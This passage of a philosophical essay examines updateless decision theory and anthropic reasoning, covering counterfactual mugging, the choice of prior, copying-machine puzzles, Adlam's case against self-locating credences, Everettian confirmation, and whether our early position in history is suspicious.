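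Many people would refuse to pay because they know the coin landed tails, so paying can't earn them anything. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* recommends committing to pay if you can do so before the toss, but refusing if you are "born into" the problem, because the heads world doesn't exist. How strong this reply is depends on what the weights on worlds mean. In the comments on the post, its author accepts Dai's reading, on which only one world is real. If every possible world is real, refusing to pay deprives someone who exists of the $10,000.

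However, a person who updates could say that she is indifferent to what happens in worlds where she does not exist, rather than that those worlds are unreal. This indifference usually leads to the same choices as updating, because she gives those worlds a constant value, which does not affect how she ranks her options. Fallenstein objected that this approach goes wrong when agents can affect whether they exist.

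Suppose a machine will create a doctor in a town with 100 dying patients, but only if it predicts that she would treat them. If her policy is to treat them, she exists and saves 60, and she counts the 40 deaths as −40. If her policy is to refuse, she never exists and all 100 die. If she counts every world without her as 0, refusing scores higher, although she is supposed to be an altruist. Counting those worlds as −50 would reverse her choice. Once her policy affects whether she exists, the constant value she assigns to worlds without her can change her choice, and being indifferent to what happens in those worlds does not determine what that value should be.

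Dai asked whether an agent could care somewhat about worlds it is not in, but less than about its own. Let w be the weight it gives to an outcome in such a world, relative to the same outcome in its own. The doctor then counts the 100 deaths as −100w, and chooses to treat the patients if w is more than 0.4. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays $100 for the sake of $10,000 if w is more than 1/100. If the prize were only $101, it would pay only if w were more than 100/101. An agent with w between these two values therefore pays for the larger prize and refuses for the smaller one, which many people think is right. A fully updateless agent pays for both.

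Under the intermediate view, the agent's preferences still conflict over time. Before the toss, the agent is in neither the heads world nor the tails world and weights them equally, so it wants to bind itself to pay even for the smaller prize, but after the toss it wants to be free of that commitment. Dai also suggested splitting the agent's values into concern for others, which never changes, and concern for itself, which changes with what the agent observes.

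### Updateless with respect to which prior?

An agent that expects these conflicts has a reason to change itself so that it no longer updates. In the discussion under the post defending updating, Dai argued that if most agents make this change, or descend from agents that did, nearly all observer-moments will belong to agents that don't update. It would be strange, Dai thought, if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. The post's author replied that those agents are keeping commitments their predecessors made, whereas nobody has committed him to anything. He would be willing to become updateless from now on, using the prior he has at the time of the change, which would reflect everything he has learned up to then.

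Dai asked why it should be that prior and not an earlier one. A man might resolve to keep studying philosophy and, if he eventually decides that updatelessness is right, to adopt the prior he has today. If he does decide that, he may reflect that he would have made the same resolution at 15 if he had known about the idea. He didn't make it then only by accident, and he can still correct this by adopting the prior he had at 15. Another participant asked whether anyone would want to give their ten-year-old self that kind of power.

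The agent's choice can depend on the date of the prior it uses. Suppose a woman of 40 knows that a claim is false, but at 15 she gave it an even chance of being true. A predictor tells her that if the claim had been true, it would have given her $1,000, provided that she would pay it $100 if the claim was false. Paying is worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = $450 by the prior she had at 15, and −$100 by the one she has now. UDT requires her to use her prior but doesn't specify which of these that is.

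Going back to the beginning would not help if the claim is mathematical. An agent that has done no calculations cannot work out which policy is best. But it learns something from each calculation, and someone could argue that it should have chosen its policy before learning that.

A poor prior often does little harm, because the best policy can prescribe a different act for each observation. It does harm when the agent has to sacrifice something in this world for the sake of others, since no observation will reduce the weight it gives them. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a post from 2025, argues that consistency and learning can conflict at the extremes, and treats UDT as one of those extremes. It also suggests that agents who try to do well across a mathematical multiverse would lose out in our universe to agents who care only about this one. In the discussion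 that followed, Dai doubted that any amount of evidence or intelligence could rule out such a multiverse, and the author put the probability of something like it at about a third. An agent that updates could let later arguments settle this, but an updateless one has to decide how much weight to give the multiverse before it hears them.

Theorists have made some progress on working out when an agent would want to stay updateless. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents preserve their own properties over time, which it calls "tiling", and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT. Such results can show that an agent would endorse its own way of choosing, but not that it chooses well, since an agent with a foolish prior might endorse itself just as firmly.

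In 2023 Dai himself wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He recalls that it originally looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that the remaining problems would stay open for so long.

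## What should such an agent expect to see?

Someone about to step into a copying machine may want to know what will happen to her as well as what to do. Suppose the machine copies a woman and, an hour later, copies the copy, so that three people remember stepping in. Before stepping in, what probability should she assign to remaining the original?

She might reason in stages. The first copying leaves two people, so her chance of being the original is 1/2, and the second copying can't change this because it happens to somebody else. Or she might look only at the end, when three people remember being her, and put the chance at 1/3. UDT gives neither answer, because its score doesn't use the chance of becoming a particular person.

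*The I-Less Eye*, by the LessWrong user rwallace, describes a more extreme case. The law lets a man have 99 copies of himself but leaves all his property to the original. If a machine makes the copies one at a time and tells each its number before making the next, he seems to have a 1/2 chance of staying the original at every step. His chance of keeping his property would then be 0.5⁹⁹, or about one in 10³⁰. If another machine makes all 99 at once, his chance is 1%, although the same hundred people exist at the end. He pays extra for the second machine, then learns that it also makes the copies one at a time, at three milliseconds each.

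The post concludes that expecting to become someone is not a basic feature of the world, so questions about it need not have a single answer once people can be copied, just as we don't need a final answer to whether a virus is alive. One commenter rejected even the first probability of 1/2. He expected with certainty to be the original and with certainty to be the copy, since both would remember having expected it.

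### Why weighting the moments is not enough

UDASSA gives each of the three women's moments a weight. If the directions for locating the moments are equally long, the moments have equal weights. If the directions follow a person through time and need an extra bit at each copying, the original has half the total weight and the others have a quarter each. But the theory does not link moments into lives, so before the woman steps in, she cannot use either set of weights to work out what to expect.

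She could assume that her chance of becoming someone is proportional to that person's weight. But with equal weights, her chance of being the original would fall from 1/2 after the first copying to 1/3 after the second, even though the original never turns into anyone else in between.

Dai posed a similar puzzle to his mailing list in 1998. A woman sees how a fair coin lands. If the coin lands heads, a machine then duplicates her. If a hundred people do this, about 50 see heads, and afterwards about 100 of the roughly 150 people remember heads. Should she expect to remember heads with probability 1/2 or 2/3? Christopher Maloney, who revived the puzzle in 1999, found 2/3 hard to reconcile with having a stream of consciousness, since nobody who sees heads forgets it. Finney replied that this reasoning relies on ordinary experience, which does not include copying machines.

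Dai had stopped using UDASSA to make decisions and used UDT instead, but he told Ngo that he still used UDASSA for unconditional expectation, meaning what sort of moment one should expect to find oneself in. He remained confused about conditional expectation, meaning what someone who sees one thing now should expect to see next. He also disliked that the expectations he got from UDASSA played no part in his decisions. Keeping expectations separate from decisions prevents him from counting copies twice, but it also means that he could change all his expectations without changing anything he does.

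### Can a bet replace the expectation?

*Subjective anticipation as a decision process* recommends replacing such questions with decision problems. For the woman whose copy is copied, each answer is then correct for a different bet. Suppose a ticket pays its holder £1 if she is the original, and a pound is worth the same whichever woman has it. If all three women buy tickets at the end, they win £1 between them, so each should pay up to a third of a pound. If the two women who exist before the second copying buy tickets then, each should pay up to half a pound.

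Finney tried the same approach on Dai's puzzle. Suppose the woman can take a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails. The machine duplicates people but not their money. If she receives her winnings before it duplicates her, her two successors share $10, and the bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 15 = −$2.50. If each successor receives $10 afterwards, the bet is worth ½ × 20 − ½ × 15 = $2.50. If the prize is a kiss whose memory is worth $10, she should accept even if she gets it before the duplication, because the machine copies memories. Finney used a 2/3 chance of heads, but the updateless calculation leads to the same choices with a chance of ½.

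Maloney was not satisfied, because he expected to be only one person afterwards and saw no reason to care that a copy also had $10. An agent can't put a definite value on a bet until it has decided whose winnings count, and many people decide that by asking who they will be.

Dai imagines a man who will be tortured in an hour and could spend that hour making copies of himself who won't be tortured. With 99 copies, he might expect to be one of them and put his chance of torture at 1%, but there would be just as much torture as before. Dai suspects that expectation is an evolved habit that will become harmful once people can copy their minds. He concedes that people state much of what they want in terms of what they will experience, and that there is no obvious way to translate such wants into preferences that UDT can use.

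Dai suggested that someone unwilling to give up the habit could make a copy that switches to UDT before it starts running. The copy would get most of the resources and protect the original, who could keep living an ordinary life. When Dai was asked about the problem again twelve years later, he knew of no significant progress.

Yudkowsky objected that he can use UDT to decide what to do but not to predict what he will see next. A defender of bets can partly answer this, because people use expectations partly to decide what to prepare for. One of Matolcsi's readers described expecting an event as betting one's time on thinking about its consequences. Suppose the woman can rehearse for life either as the original or as a copy, and rehearsing would help each person equally. She should rehearse for life as a copy, since two of the three people will be copies. But this won't satisfy someone who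 wants to know whether the torture will happen to *him*.

One participant in another discussion with Dai thought that people who were copied many times could learn what to expect from how often they saw each outcome. Dai replied with a game in which, each round, a machine turns person A into three people, labelled A, B and C, who guess whether they are A before seeing their labels. For each correct guess, a further copy of the guesser eats a cake. The experimenters then delete everyone but A and start again. The survivor remembers being A every time, yet "not A" is the better guess because it wins twice as much cake. The participant thought that deleting people was cheating. If we count the deleted people, only a third of the labels are A, but whether to count them is part of what the experiment was supposed to settle.

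### Adlam's case against a right answer

Emily Adlam argues in *Against Self-Location* (2024) that some of these probabilities have no correct value. She calls uncertainty about location *pure* if all the places one might be are in the same world. The three women have pure uncertainty if they know exactly what the machine did but don't yet know which of them is which. Someone who wakes without a clock does not have pure uncertainty about the time, because she woke at only one time that morning in each possible world, and facts about sleep make some of those worlds more likely than others. No such facts can help the three women, because no process placed each of them in one body instead of another.

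In Adlam's practical argument, experimenters assign the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 to five copies of a person, then feed each copy in proportion to her number, so they end up with very different masses. Each has to bet on her own number before she can find out anything about her body. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10. Either goal fixes the credences they should act on, so they have nothing left to learn by experiment. A gambler who wants to maximize her winnings at dice still has to find out how often each face comes up. Adlam concludes that pure self-locating credences only record how much the agent cares about each candidate, like Greaves's caring measure.

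Many philosophers would reply that reason requires equal credence in each candidate, whatever one's goals. But in *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam points out that equal credence depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divided the results of a die roll into "one" and "not one", equal credence would give "one" a probability of 1/2. We reject this division because people throw dice in a way that favors no face. In pure cases, no similar process determines which candidate one is, so we don't have this reason to prefer one division over another.

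Kelvin McQueen suggested a harder objection. If none of the 1,000 people with your experiences is simulated, you can be certain that you are not. If just one of them is, surely you should still be nearly certain. Adlam replies that your certainty in the first case can rest on the claim that experiences like yours are incompatible with being simulated, and that this claim is false in the second case, however few of the people are simulated.

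This blocks the inference, but it still allows you to be 99% confident that you are the simulated one. If all 1,000 people believed this, 999 would be badly wrong. On Adlam's view, this is a fault only if we have already decided to give all 1,000 people equal weight. Many people will find that hard to accept. An updateless agent can avoid the issue when it acts, because its decisions don't depend on this credence.

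### Learning when every outcome occurs

An agent that never treats "I see this" as evidence about where it is can still act as if it had learned from an experiment. In ordinary cases its policy makes up for the missing update, as the gardener's did. Suppose a particle will be measured as "up" 80% of the time under one theory and 50% under another, and the agent gives each theory a prior of 1/2. Worlds where it sees "up" have a total weight of 0.40 under the first theory and 0.25 under the second, so after seeing "up" it acts as if the first theory were 62% likely (0.40/0.65).

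Now suppose that both theories are versions of Everett's and disagree only about whether the "up" branch has a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. Both outcomes occur under each theory, so the fact that somebody saw "up" favours neither. What the agent learns depends on how it weights the branches.

| How the agent weights branches | Acts as if the 80% theory were this likely after one "up" | After one "down" | After 80 "up" in 100 trials |
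|---|---|---|---|
| By the weights in each theory | 62% | 29% | Almost 100% |
| Equally, with one branch for each possible record | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last column, the agent in the first row acts on odds of more than 200 million to one. The agent in the second row learns nothing, because every possible record of 100 trials occurs once under both theories.

In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves defends updating by the rule in the first row. She imagines that Alice decides before an experiment what to believe after each possible reading. Alice can't plan to react differently to the same reading under different theories, because she won't know which is true. Her plan is therefore a policy in the updateless sense, although it prescribes beliefs rather than actions. Greaves argues that if Alice already bets according to branch weights, a bookmaker could exploit any plan that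 departs from the rule. Following the rule also gives her the best beliefs on average, when her future branches are weighted by how much she cares about them.

Greaves also shows that if Alice treats the mere occurrence of an outcome as her evidence, Everett's theory gains support from every result whose probability is below one under a rival theory, because Everett's theory implies that the result was certain to occur somewhere. In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Myrvold (2008) develop an account in which observed frequencies support a branching theory just as they support a theory of chance. The account does not assume that the world branches.

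Greaves credits Tim Maudlin with the objection that how much someone cared about a branch yesterday cannot be a reason to believe anything today, especially if the experiment took place before they were born. She answers that people who have not yet seen the result are uncertain which branch they are on. They can take it as a basic principle that their credences should match the branch weights, as most people do with ordinary chances. They can then use the plan made in advance to check that their beliefs fit their bets.

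Adlam rejects that principle. She had already argued against such confirmation in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015). If Everett is right, someone who reads a measurement result learns only where they are. If purely self-locating information should never change their view of which world is actual, no result can favour Everett's theory over any other theory that allows it. Adlam also warns that Greaves's rule can make people increasingly confident in theories on which the number of copies keeps growing.

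Bradley argues in *Confirmation in a Branching World* that learning where we are involves the same selection effects as sampling from a population. On that view, seeing "up" can be evidence about the branches, just as drawing a red ball is evidence about an urn. But Adlam argues that nobody draws us from the branches as someone draws a ball from an urn.

An updateless physicist can act as Greaves recommends without settling this dispute, but only if she cares about branches in proportion to their weights in whichever theory is true. If she cared equally about every record, no series of results would change her bets or show her that she was wrong to care equally. Dawid and Thébault (2014) raise a related objection, that Deutsch and Wallace's approach gives no basis for rejecting Everett's theory when the data contradict the Born rule.

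Even the recommended policy fails in some branches. If the 80% theory is true, some people still see "up" only fifty times in a hundred, and they will bet heavily on the wrong theory. The policy is good because the branches whose records favour the 50% theory together have less than a thousandth of the total weight. Bostrom makes a similar point in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* about very large universes, where every possible observation is made by someone but observers misled by chance are extremely rare. In both cases, the agent needs a reason to give rare observers little weight.

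### Is it a coincidence that we seem to be somewhere important?

Ngo was suspicious that ADT seems to imply people should act as if they were in an important position, when we do seem to be in one. The podcast notes for *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* describe our position as suspicious in itself, because if 1,000 trillion people will eventually live, only one in 10,000 of them will be among the first 100 billion, as we are.

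We cannot predict our position from ADT's advice. Similarly, the woman with the ticket bets as if she were ill, even though she is usually in the comfortable situation. Ngo tried to turn the advice into a prediction but failed because his probabilities changed with the bet.

Selection explains part of the match. The advice makes a difference only to people who cannot rule out being somewhere important, so those who find it striking will tend to be people whose own time seems crucial. Selection does not explain why we are among them.

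Dai thought UDASSA might explain why our time seems so important. Later civilisations may often simulate a time like ours, out of curiosity about their ancestors, to bargain with other civilisations or to collect their philosophical ideas. Moments like ours would then have a lot of weight. But the impression of importance would be mostly false, unless the simulated people's choices also matter a great deal. Ordinary errors like that of Li Si, the Qin minister, can also make false impressions of importance common, without any simulations. Such errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even MacAskill grants that our time is unusual.

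Our early position may also be a coincidence that needs no further explanation. Every history with 1,000 trillion people has a first 100 billion, and all of them could find their position suspicious. If Adlam is right that nothing assigned us our place among those people, then our being early was never a one in 10,000 event that should surprise us. A believer in SSA will disagree and conclude that the future is probably shorter. The updateless agent can decide what to do without settling that argument.
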